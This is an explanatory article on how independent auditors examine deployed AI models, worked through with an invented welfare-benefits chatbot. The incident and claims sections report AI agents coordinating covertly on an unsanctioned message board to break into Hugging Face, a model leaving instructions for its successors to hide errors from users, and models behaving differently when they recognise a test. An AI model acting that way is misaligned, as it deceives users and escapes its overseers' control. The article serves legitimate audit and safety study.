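# Third-Party Audits of Deployed AI Models: How Auditors Find Behaviour, Limitations and Risks

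## What a third-party audit of an AI model is

A third-party audit of an AI model is an examination of the model, or of a product that contains it, by an organisation independent of both the model's developer and the body that deploys it. Auditors try to find out how the model behaves, under what conditions it fails and whom its failures could harm. The company or body being audited is called the auditee. AI companies test their own models before release, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why that is not enough: a close-knit team tends to stop questioning its own assumptions, and the people who judge whether a product is safe work for a company that wants to launch it.

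### First, second and third parties

The distinction between first, second and third parties comes from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking products and services against requirements, classifies assessors by their interest in the thing assessed. The first party provides it, the second party has a user's interest in it, and the third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it. For a chatbot that advises people on whether they qualify for a public benefit, the developer's own safety tests are a first-party assessment. A trial that the welfare office runs before buying the chatbot is a second-party assessment, and an examination by a research institute with no connection to either is a third-party assessment.

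Sources disagree about whether an auditor hired by the developer is a first, second or third party. ISO/IEC treats a consultant under the provider's control as a first party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the developer's contractors, including large accounting firms, as second parties, and reserves the third for organisations with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same distinction but calls auditors hired by the auditee "external". *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) accepts as a third party an ostensibly independent body hired for the purpose, such as the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook hired in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. The sources also classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC lists those that protect consumers among second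 parties, while *Outsider Oversight* gives the US Food and Drug Administration as an example of a third party.

The stricter usage is reasonable because a contract and a fee give the auditee some influence over the auditor. But it would also exclude most of the work that goes deeper than a model's public interface, because developers typically share non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, as Brundage and colleagues report. Organisational independence is the more workable test, provided that auditors disclose the contract and the fee so that readers can weigh them.

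### Two senses of "audit"

In the strict sense, an auditor checks a claim or a system against criteria set in advance. ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines the term this way, and financial auditors do something similar. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that the auditor must have formal access to the system and that the audit must end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. New York City's law on hiring software, which requires an independent bias audit, belongs to this tradition.

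Other authors use "audit" to mean an open-ended investigation of what a model does. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) calls this a risk audit, as distinct from a compliance audit, which checks a model against set standards. It argues that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance about large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which developers train on huge quantities of text. Such models had no established standards at the time, and each serves so many purposes that the rules of any single sector fit it badly. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators told NPR that their field still had no standards for how they work with AI companies or what their reports must contain.

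Both senses have drawbacks. A system can meet every stated criterion and still cause harm that none of them covers. An open-ended investigation can catch that harm, but it may end without a verdict, and a second team might reach different findings. The strict sense also excludes some of the most influential work in the field. Raji and colleagues note that scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profits is not conventionally considered auditing, although it has exposed serious faults in AI products. A comprehensive audit needs open-ended investigation to identify which questions to ask, and stated criteria to judge the model against.

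### Benchmarks, red teaming, certificates and incident investigations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so auditors can use it to compare models. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions from 38 subject areas and gives a percentage score for truthfulness. Mökander and colleagues point out that a high score does not imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised domain. An auditor could run all 817 questions on the benefits chatbot without learning whether it answers questions about the benefit rules correctly.

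The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* defines red teaming as deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. For example, a red teamer might pose as a welfare applicant and rephrase a request until the chatbot explains how to hide savings from the welfare office. One success proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary applicants would run into it.

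Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements. For example, an organisation can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate applies to the organisation's management procedures and does not show how often its chatbot gives wrong advice. An audit may supply the evidence for a certificate, but many audits produce only findings and recommendations.

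An incident investigation starts from something that has gone wrong and works backwards. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed in August. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined how the agents had used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. METR wants such investigations to establish how the agents misbehaved and the root cause in training or deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI limited this one to one week of a two-month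 episode, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports. Even a full reconstruction of the two months would not show how often such agents misbehave in general, because it would cover only one episode.

### A short history

AI auditing owes as much to social science as to accounting. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied discrimination by sending landlords and employers matched applicants who differ, as far as possible, only in race or sex. In the best-known such study, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers using this method must control what the employer sees but do not need to know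 how the employer decides, so the method also suits software whose workings are secret. *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, proposed using it on internet platforms. Mökander and colleagues date the field from that article.

Audits of face analysis made the approach famous. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, adding products from Amazon and Kairos, and found that the original three had improved.

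Outside testing of language models grew from 2022. That year a Stanford group published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which compared 30 models under the same conditions, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 months before its release. Government institutes in Britain and the United States later began testing models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced embedded evaluators in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. These are outside assessors who work inside the developer's organisation with access similar to an employee's.

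### What auditors examine

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product around it, with its instructions, tools, filters, interface and users. In the benefits chatbot, the system might include an instruction to answer only from current regulations, a search tool that retrieves them and a filter that turns away questions about immigration. Changing any of these can alter the advice an applicant receives, even if the network stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole system. Testing the whole system is harder, however. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation in the results.

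Behaviour is what the model does under stated conditions, and how often. If the chatbot gives wrong advice in 6 of 100 conversations about irregular earnings, that is a finding about behaviour, and it means little without the conditions. A limitation is a condition under which the model does not do what its users expect. If the chatbot's knowledge stops at last year's income thresholds, it has a limitation, even if no one has asked about this year's yet. A risk is a possible harm, which auditors judge by how likely it is and how bad it would be. For example, the chatbot might tell a person entitled to the benefit that she is not, so she never applies and falls behind with the rent. The same 6% error rate would pose a much smaller risk if a caseworker checked every answer.

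### The three layers

Mökander and colleagues divide the work among three kinds of audit, each of which supplies material to the others.

| Layer | What the auditors examine | When | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer's procedures, division of responsibilities, risk management and records of how it built the model | Before others adapt the model | The model's intended and disallowed uses, with its documentation |
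| Model audit | The model's performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, leakage of training data and truthfulness, and the training data themselves | After initial training, before adaptation | A report on capabilities and limitations |
| Application audit | The product's purpose, its legality and its effects on people and the environment | Before deployment and continuously afterwards | Logs of outputs and their effects |

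For the benefits chatbot, the governance auditors would record whether the developer permits the model's use for advice on legal entitlements. The model auditors might find that it makes mistakes when a question involves several numerical thresholds. The application auditors would then check at the welfare office whether the permitted uses cover the chatbot and whether its designers have allowed for this weakness, perhaps by using a calculator for the arithmetic. The developer would receive their logs of wrong advice and could use them to retrain the model or correct its documentation. The governance auditors would also check that the developer has a procedure for acting on such feedback.

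Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing the application layer alone is not enough, even if harm happens where people use a product, because some problems, such as poor sourcing of training data, are best dealt with upstream. They concede that other problems are hard to assess in a model audit. What counts as unjust discrimination, for example, varies with context and jurisdiction, so a model audit can reveal little about it. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the scheme to models that produce images, audio and code. The scheme's weak point is how information passes between the layers. Full governance reports usually stay with the developer's management, so the welfare office depends on whatever extract the developer releases. Some proposals don't cover all three layers. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on developers of the most capable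 models and leave out companies that only deploy them.

### The order of work

A comprehensive audit runs roughly as follows. The auditors define the use case (a stated purpose, user and setting) and write down the claims and criteria they will use to judge the model. They also have to negotiate access early, because it affects the whole audit. Some auditors can only type in questions and read answers, while others can inspect the network's internals. Together with people who know the setting, they list who could be harmed and how, and rank these risks. They explore the model by hand and with the help of other AI models, watching for behaviour that isn't on the list. They turn the most serious concerns into tests, each with a set of inputs and a scorer, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is a failure. They run enough trials to estimate each failure rate and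 attach a confidence interval, a range of values for the true rate that is compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level. They also look for limitations that the product's documentation leaves out. Finally, they report their findings, the conditions under which those findings hold, and what the developer, the deployer and the users should do about them.

Auditors begin with risk identification, using their judgement to list possible harms before they run any statistics, because they have to choose what to look for before they can test for it. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues draw on four years of assessing AI products for clients and write that "one cannot test for everything". Their example is software that ranks job applicants. A tester has to decide which errors to count. Rejecting qualified people is unfair to them, whereas recommending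 unqualified people for jobs in medicine or engineering endangers others. The tester must also decide which groups to compare, since an acceptable overall error rate can hide a much higher one for a minority. Statistical techniques can't make these decisions, which determine what data the tester has to collect.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition, but before 2019 it did not measure differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore overlooked for years that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Testing with more photographs would have made the overall error rates more precise but would not have revealed this disparity.

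The order is not rigid. Hasan and colleagues feed their test results back into the risk assessment, so an unexpected result can add a harm to the list. But a test can only reveal problems in the kinds of cases its designers thought to include. Ten thousand questions from typical applicants would give a very precise error rate for the benefits chatbot, but might include none from parents who share custody of a child. An adviser who has met such parents can prevent this by mentioning them before the auditors draw the sample.

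## Choosing the use case, the claims and the criteria

Before anyone lists harms or draws a sample, the auditors and the auditee must agree in writing on which version of which system the auditors will examine, for what purpose and which users, over what period, and what will count as a problem. The scope for the benefits chatbot might look like this.

| Question | Answer | Consequence for the audit |
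|---|---|---|
| Which version? | The release of 1 October, with that day's instructions, search tool and filters | The findings may not hold after an update to any of these |
| What purpose? | Telling people whether they are likely to qualify and how to apply | Advice on appeals falls outside the audit |
| Which users? | Adults asking on their own behalf, with no caseworker present | Wrong answers reach people who can't easily check them |
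| What period? | October to January | The yearly change in income thresholds falls inside it |
| What counts as a problem? | An answer that would lead an eligible person not to apply, or an ineligible person to apply | The auditors count these two errors separately |

The first row covers the whole system as well as the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body of large AI developers, recommends testing both, because comparing the results shows how much the safeguards contribute. The choice of period can matter just as much. METR, for instance, saw one week of the two-month Hugging Face episode. Auditees often have a say in all five answers. OpenAI, for example, will limit one outside team's access to agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers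 to assess AI safety*. Auditors should therefore publish the scope with the findings, so that readers can see what the audit left out.

### What an error costs

The welfare office can learn little about risk from an error rate until someone works out what harm the errors do, which depends on the use case. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, from the risk it poses. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety test measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, rather than how capable the model is.

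Suppose the welfare office is choosing between two versions of its chatbot, and 1,000 people consult each. Version A gives 60 wrong answers: it tells 50 ineligible people that they qualify and 10 eligible people that they don't. Version B gives only 40 wrong answers, but 10 are of the first kind and 30 of the second. An ineligible person who applies wastes an afternoon, worth perhaps $40. An eligible person who stays away loses six months of a $300 benefit, or $1,800. The expected harm is the number of errors of each kind multiplied by their cost:

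- Version A: 50 × $40 + 10 × $1,800 = $20,000
- Version B: 10 × $40 + 30 × $1,800 = $54,400

Version B makes a third fewer errors but causes more than two and a half times as much harm. If the office used the model only to write practice questions for trainee caseworkers, who check them against the rules, either version would cause almost no harm.

The dollar figures are a judgement and leave out consequences such as eviction, but the auditors can check how much the ranking depends on them. Version B is worse whenever wrongly putting someone off costs more than twice as much as a wasted application, so the ranking holds for a wide range of figures. Auditors without a use case, like those who examined the language model RoBERTa, have no such costs to work with.

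### Describing the context before choosing metrics

Auditors have to study the setting to find out the consequences of errors. In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan propose that auditors do this before choosing any metric. The auditors first establish the audit's purpose. A regulator may want to know whether a system meets a legal standard, a vendor or buyer may want to reduce its risks, and a member of the public may want a general ethical assessment before voting or investing.

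The auditors then describe the social and technical context in which people develop, sell and use the system. Brown and colleagues list questions for this step. What is the system's stated purpose, and does the body deploying it understand that purpose in the same way? How do people use the outputs, and can a human intervene? Does the developer update the system, and how often? How well do the training data represent the people the system will affect? What harms already arise from the human decisions that the system will support or replace? The auditors turn to metrics such as accuracy, bias, stability, transparency and potential for abuse only after answering these questions.

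Brown and colleagues' main example is a tool that scores the risk of a loan. Statistical bias in the scores matters, but the harm may depend more on how a loan officer uses them. Brown and colleagues conclude that two technically identical algorithms can get very different audit results. The benefits chatbot's audit results could also vary with how it is used. Staff in one welfare office might book an appointment for everyone who asks, while staff in another might treat the chatbot's advice as a decision and refuse an appointment to anybody it has called "probably ineligible".

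Asking about existing harms also gives auditors a baseline. If caseworkers on the telephone wrongly discourage 5% of eligible callers, a chatbot that discourages 3% may be an improvement, though 3% would look bad compared with perfection. The proposal's weakness is that there is always more social context to describe. Brown and colleagues call their framework a sketch that needs more development, and auditors with a fixed budget would have to decide for themselves when they know enough.

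### The operational design domain

Safety engineers record the setting in a more disciplined way, as an operational design domain, which describes the conditions under which a system's designers intend it to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a car's domain might be motorways in clear weather. Evidence that the car is safe there does not show that it is safe on city streets or in a storm.

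Khlaaf argues for extending the idea to AI in general. She thinks most assessments of algorithms examine a system's general properties without specifying the conditions of use, so neither deployers nor auditors can tell when the system is outside the conditions it can handle. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no standard procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She therefore thinks it is unproductive to insist that assessors first work out how to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task.

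Her version of the domain has five categories: the application; the users and other people involved; the routes by which harm or an attack can arise, such as training data or the interface; protected characteristics, including age, disability and language; and assets such as data and computing equipment. Assessors must go through every category, even where they expect no risk. For the benefits chatbot, whoever fills in the language entry would have to say whether the designers had planned for applicants who write in broken English.

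The idea transfers imperfectly to chatbots. A car can detect rain or a change of road, but a chatbot's conditions consist largely of what people type, and an applicant can move from income to immigration status in one sentence. The domain therefore has to include what the system should do at its limits, such as referring the applicant to a caseworker, and the auditors have to test that too. A deployer could also draw the domain so narrowly that the difficult cases fall outside it. If the welfare office excluded people with irregular earnings, the auditors could check logs of real conversations to see how many such people use the chatbot anyway.

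The auditors also cannot simply adopt the designers' purpose as their criterion. Khlaaf objects to the common practice of calling a system safe because it does what its designers intended, since the intention itself can cause harm. If the office had bought the chatbot to cut the number of applications, a version that discouraged eligible people from applying would serve that purpose and still harm them.

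### Models that have no single domain

The same general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and keep lonely people company. Khlaaf says such a model has too many applications for its overall risk to be tractable to evaluate, so she recommends assessing each intended use separately. That suits the welfare office, which has one use in mind, but it is harder for a developer that doesn't know what its customers will build. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that no one can put a model in every environment it might encounter, so the company uses tests and observations in more constrained settings as proxies.

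One reply is to audit a sample of representative uses. This could combine the most common uses with some rare ones in which a mistake would be very serious, because a sample based on traffic alone would miss those. But results from a sample are hard to generalise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, makes a similar point about moving from laboratory to workplace. It cites a randomised trial in which METR found that, contrary to expectations, people took longer over software tasks when they used AI tools. The trial dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about today's tools, but it illustrates why auditors should not infer usefulness at work from success on a benchmark.

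The other reply is to audit the developer's claims about the model. A specific claim limits the work because auditors need only the evidence that bears on it. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes two ways to gather this evidence, confirmatory and robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, auditors examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they apply independent methods. A confirmatory assessment alone would be the weaker check if the developer had chosen the wrong tests.

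### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, centres on claim-based auditing. It proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report publicly, borrowing from auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. A forerunner of this approach is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer might build a safety case to show that scheming was unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

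Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published a day after the principles, narrowed the subject to subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. It listed four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements, reports that six Apollo staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months and assess the four claims in two stages. One report will cover training incentives and the other the remaining claims.

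The claims differ in what it would take to refute them.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | What a clean result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training records in which the model earned more reward for undermining oversight | Incentives that the auditors did not recognise |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | A repeatable test in which the model tries to undermine its controls, and no instruction or misunderstanding explains it | Behaviour that the tests failed to provoke |
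| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's records | Use that nobody recorded or monitored |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Known cases of subversion in which the model's written reasoning gave no sign of it | Kinds of subversion missing from the known cases |

Auditors cannot test the first claim by examining only the finished model. Apollo Research lists the relevant material as intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at training tasks, the tasks themselves, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. OpenAI has already published one such warning sign. UA.News reports that, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The first claim would be false for that model if the records showed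 that training had rewarded this behaviour, but it could still be true if the behaviour arose for some other reason.

The second claim is easy to refute and hard to support, because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. This does not always make the model look better. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may be more dependable for ranking models than for showing that a model will never misbehave. Redwood Research is more sceptical, arguing that developers and evaluators overstate the reliability of alignment assessments, and that neither capability tests nor exercises in which auditors look for a deliberately planted flaw strongly support these assessments.

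A single attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, so subversion has to be defined precisely. Breaking into another company's servers is serious, but it counts as subversion in Apollo's sense only if the agent was also undermining its own or its successors' controls. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because if monitors cannot detect subversive reasoning, an absence of alerts is weak evidence that no attempt occurred.

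OpenAI's wording of two claims is weaker than Apollo's original. In October Apollo wrote that tests should suggest the model has no propensity for subversion, while OpenAI wrote only that tests do not elicit it. Apollo also wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected", which OpenAI changed to "detectable". Legible reasoning that no monitor reads would satisfy OpenAI's version but not Apollo's. Auditors who work from claims need to settle such wording before they begin, because it determines what they can conclude.

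### Claims and open-ended searches

METR's assignment at OpenAI is closer to an open-ended audit. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (a form of training by reward), including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. According to the text that Mowshowitz quotes, METR is to set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and revise its searches and experiments as it goes.

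A claim-based audit is good at catching false or unsupported assurances. Its result is easy to act on, and the developer cannot later say that it promised something else. But the developer has a lot of influence over which claims are audited, and it may make none about the most important harm. For example, if the developer of the benefits chatbot claimed that 95% of its answers about income were correct, auditors could confirm the figure without noticing that the chatbot asks applicants for bank details it doesn't need. Someone reading conversations without looking for anything specific might notice this within an hour.

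If that reader found nothing, however, the welfare office would not know whether the chatbot was sound or she had looked in the wrong places. Any problems she did find could become new claims for later auditors to check. Transluce, a non-profit and another of OpenAI's four assessors, has a task between the two kinds of audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

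### One model or the whole organisation

Auditors already have to look beyond the model to judge Apollo's third claim, because they need to know which internal uses the company monitors. Several groups want outside scrutiny to extend further beyond the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model, and that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking developers to let evaluators assess their systems, any significant incidents of real-world harm, and their practices in training, deployment, oversight and safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for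 Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends starting with at least three areas: how developers monitor the agents they use internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned.

Employees can also tell outside evaluators things that no test of a model would reveal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She called the scopes of OpenAI's new assessments "very narrow". OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

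The main argument against a wider scope is that it weakens the evidence. Two teams can run the same questions on the same checkpoint and compare their results, but they can't repeat six months spent inside a company. Reuel's warning about added variation implies that a broad assessment may produce a result nobody can trace to a cause. Chen and colleagues report that evaluators already struggle to attribute a change in performance to a particular component of an agent, and that testing some agents on a single benchmark costs tens of thousands of dollars. An auditor with a fixed budget who also examines the company's procedures will have less to spend on the model. Good paperwork may also reassure readers about a bad product.

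Reuel also co-wrote the GovAI paper, and the two positions are compatible. Because an organisation is hard to measure, auditors should report findings about it separately from the model's failure rates, but its part in the risk is no smaller. A practical rule is to make the scope as wide as the claim requires. By testing the system, auditors can find out whether the benefits chatbot applies this year's income threshold correctly. If the welfare office claims that applicants will always get current advice, the auditors also need to find out who updates the regulations in the search tool, how soon after a change in the law they do so, and who checks that the update has worked.

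## How people identify risks before anything is measured

Once the scope is agreed, the auditors work out whom the system could harm and how. They read, interview people and debate the risks until they have a short list of testable concerns. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model itself. It separates risk exploration, in which auditors identify what might go wrong, from risk determination, in which they establish whether a suspected risk is real, how common it is and how severe.

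Far more of the documents deal with determining risks than with exploring them. Ten of the 58 (17.2%) include questions that prompt developers or users to think about possible failures, and three (5.2%) compare the system's failures with the judgement of human experts. By contrast, 31 (53.4%) contain quantitative results and 20 (34.5%) a pass-or-fail or similar verdict. These categories overlap, and the reviewers ran their searches in November 2024, so newer methods are missing. According to Davis and colleagues, many kinds of stakeholder can take part in exploration, but determination usually falls to developers or specialists. People who are not consulted during exploration are therefore unlikely to get a say in determination.

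### The order of work, using the benefits chatbot

The welfare office in the invented example runs a chatbot on its website, using a language model bought from a supplier. People describe their circumstances to the chatbot in their own words. Caseworkers decide every formal application, but nobody reviews what the chatbot told a person who then didn't apply. "Claimants" here means everyone who consults the chatbot about a claim, even if they never make one. About a fifth of them write in English as a second language.

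The auditors start with documents. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recommends collecting model cards, which summarise how developers built and tested a model, and datasheets, which describe a set of data. In one of its invented examples, a photo booth takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet shows that only 22.1% of the booth's training images are of people over 46, so the auditors have reason to worry about how well it works for older customers before they run any tests. For the benefits chatbot, the auditors would read the regulations, the supplier's contract, the chatbot's instructions and old complaints about the telephone line. They might notice that the supplier had tested the chatbot only on questions by fluent writers. Documents are often scattered or missing, and the auditors may have to reconstruct them with the engineers.

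Next, the auditors list the people the system affects, including some who never use it, such as a claimant's children or the charity advisers who help with appeals. Then they talk to these people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, in which the auditing firm ORCAA explains its methods, recommends keeping these conversations non-technical. The auditors describe the system simply, then ask how it could fail for this person, what harm would follow, and how it could help. A claimant might explain that she once had to repay a benefit paid in error and would give up at the first discouraging answer. The welfare office may not know this about her, and it means a wrong "no" would do much more harm than the designers assumed.

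The auditors also interview the people who built the system. Raji and colleagues suggest listening for what the developers' metrics leave out, and asking people to reconsider their first assessment by imagining that they later regret it.

Auditors can identify risks from past incidents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points to databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects reports of harm involving AI. In one case, a New York City government chatbot told users that landlords could refuse tenants on rental assistance and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Both practices are illegal. Auditors of the benefits chatbot would want to know whether it could also misstate the law to people who rely on it. But incident records are a poor guide to harms that victims don't notice. Someone whom the chatbot wrongly discourages from claiming benefits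 may never learn of the mistake, so she wouldn't report it.

The auditors use all this to write a list of possible failures, each with a person, a circumstance, something the chatbot does and a consequence. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises teams to include as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely. The auditors then have to rank them, because no budget is large enough to test them all.

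### The ethical matrix

ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, organises this work in an ethical matrix, a table of stakeholders and their concerns. The firm adapted it from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023) starts from the question "For whom could this fail?" and gives three steps: defining the use case, asking stakeholders for their concerns, then checking and prioritising those concerns. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of ORCAA slides, also includes developing statistical tests and remedies for the main risks.

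Each row represents a group with a stake in the system, including those who build and deploy it. A subgroup gets its own row if its concerns differ from those of the larger group. Sometimes a law determines which groups get rows. When ORCAA helped Colorado implement a 2021 statute against unfair discrimination by insurers, there was a row for every group within each characteristic the statute protects, such as race, religion or disability.

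The columns are the concerns people raise, good and bad. Each cell records how one concern applies to one group. ORCAA's example is software that blocks payments it classifies as fraudulent and freezes the customer's account. A false alarm is a serious problem for the customer and a moderate one for the company, which loses business. Undetected fraud costs the company money but doesn't affect honest customers.

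To rank the cells, the auditors consider how likely the harm is, how many people would suffer it and how badly, using existing data where they can. They also check for legal limits. They colour a cell red if the group could suffer severe harm or the system would break a firm rule, yellow if there is some ethical concern, and green if the system serves the group's aims and raises no concerns. Finally, they compare how the system's errors affect different groups across the whole table, because reducing errors for one group may increase them for another.

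ORCAA sketched a matrix for Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 after it gave users harmful diet advice. Visitors with eating disorders have a separate row from other visitors, and both harmful advice to them and the association's loss of public trust are marked red. ORCAA believes that an audit of this kind could have prevented the failure. The sketch is weak evidence for that, because ORCAA already knew what had gone wrong and, as it acknowledges, imagined the stakeholders' concerns instead of interviewing anyone.

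The matrix for the benefits chatbot might look like this after the interviews.

| Stakeholders | Chatbot tells eligible people they are ineligible | Chatbot tells ineligible people they qualify | Chatbot asks for details it doesn't need | People get an answer without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Red: they may lose months of income | Yellow: they waste time on an application | Yellow: a leak could expose them to fraud | Green |
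| Claimants writing in a second language | Red: the same loss, perhaps more often, and they find the official rules harder to check | Yellow: the form takes them longer | Yellow: they may not realise they can decline | Yellow: a quick answer helps only if the chatbot has understood them |
| Caseworkers | Yellow: they have to repair the damage later | Yellow: they have more claims to refuse | No concern | Green: they take fewer routine calls |
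| Welfare office | Red: unequal treatment could break equality law | Yellow: processing costs rise | Red: it could break data-protection law | Green: queues are shorter |

The second row should stay separate from the first, even though both groups want correct advice. Suppose 10,000 eligible claimants consult the chatbot in a year, 2,000 of them in a second language. An experienced adviser guesses that it might wrongly discourage 1% of fluent writers and 4% of second-language writers. That would be 80 people in each group, although there are four times as many fluent writers. The overall rate would be only 1.6%, which might reassure a manager who saw only that figure. Nobody has measured these rates yet, and the guess may be wrong, but it is enough to put the cell near the top of the list.

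The welfare office also wants the chatbot to be fast, and it would be easy to improve the last column of the matrix by making the first worse. If the chatbot asked two more questions before giving a discouraging answer, it would be slower but might mislead fewer people. The auditors can't settle this trade-off with the matrix, but they can use it to make the office aware of the trade-off.

To turn a red cell into a test, the auditors must specify the people, the circumstances, the behaviour and the comparison. "Language bias" is too vague, because a tester could check only whether the chatbot is polite in Spanish. The auditors might instead write that the chatbot wrongly tells people they don't qualify under the current rules, and does so more often when they write in a second language than when fluent writers give the same facts. Testing this claim requires measuring the error rate and how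 it differs between the two groups. The claimants being compared must have matching circumstances and a correct answer that is already known. ORCAA would also have the office agree a limit beyond which it must act, and has a separate framework, Explainable Fairness, for deciding which differences between groups are legitimate.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The matrix is good at bringing out who would suffer, but it doesn't take the auditors through the machinery step by step. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard technique in aerospace and medical devices, does. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the procedure. Analysts list the system's functions or the steps of a process, then the ways in which each could go wrong. A filter, for instance, might let everything through, catch only part of what it should, or block too much. For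 every failure they identify the effect, the cause and the controls that might reveal it, and give three scores from 1 to 10:

- severity, where 10 is the worst effect;
- occurrence, where 10 is the most likely;
- detection, where 10 is the hardest to notice.

They multiply these to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 and deal with the highest numbers first.

One of the benefits chatbot's steps is to extract a claimant's income from what she writes. Suppose a Spanish speaker mentions "a pension for my son", meaning child maintenance, because *pensión* can mean either in Spanish. In this invented scheme, a pension counts as income but maintenance doesn't. The chatbot adds the maintenance to her wages and tells her she earns too much. The analysts score this failure 8 for severity, since she may lose months of benefit, 3 for occurrence, and 8 for difficulty of detection, because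 she has no reason to complain. The risk priority number is 8 × 3 × 8 = 192.

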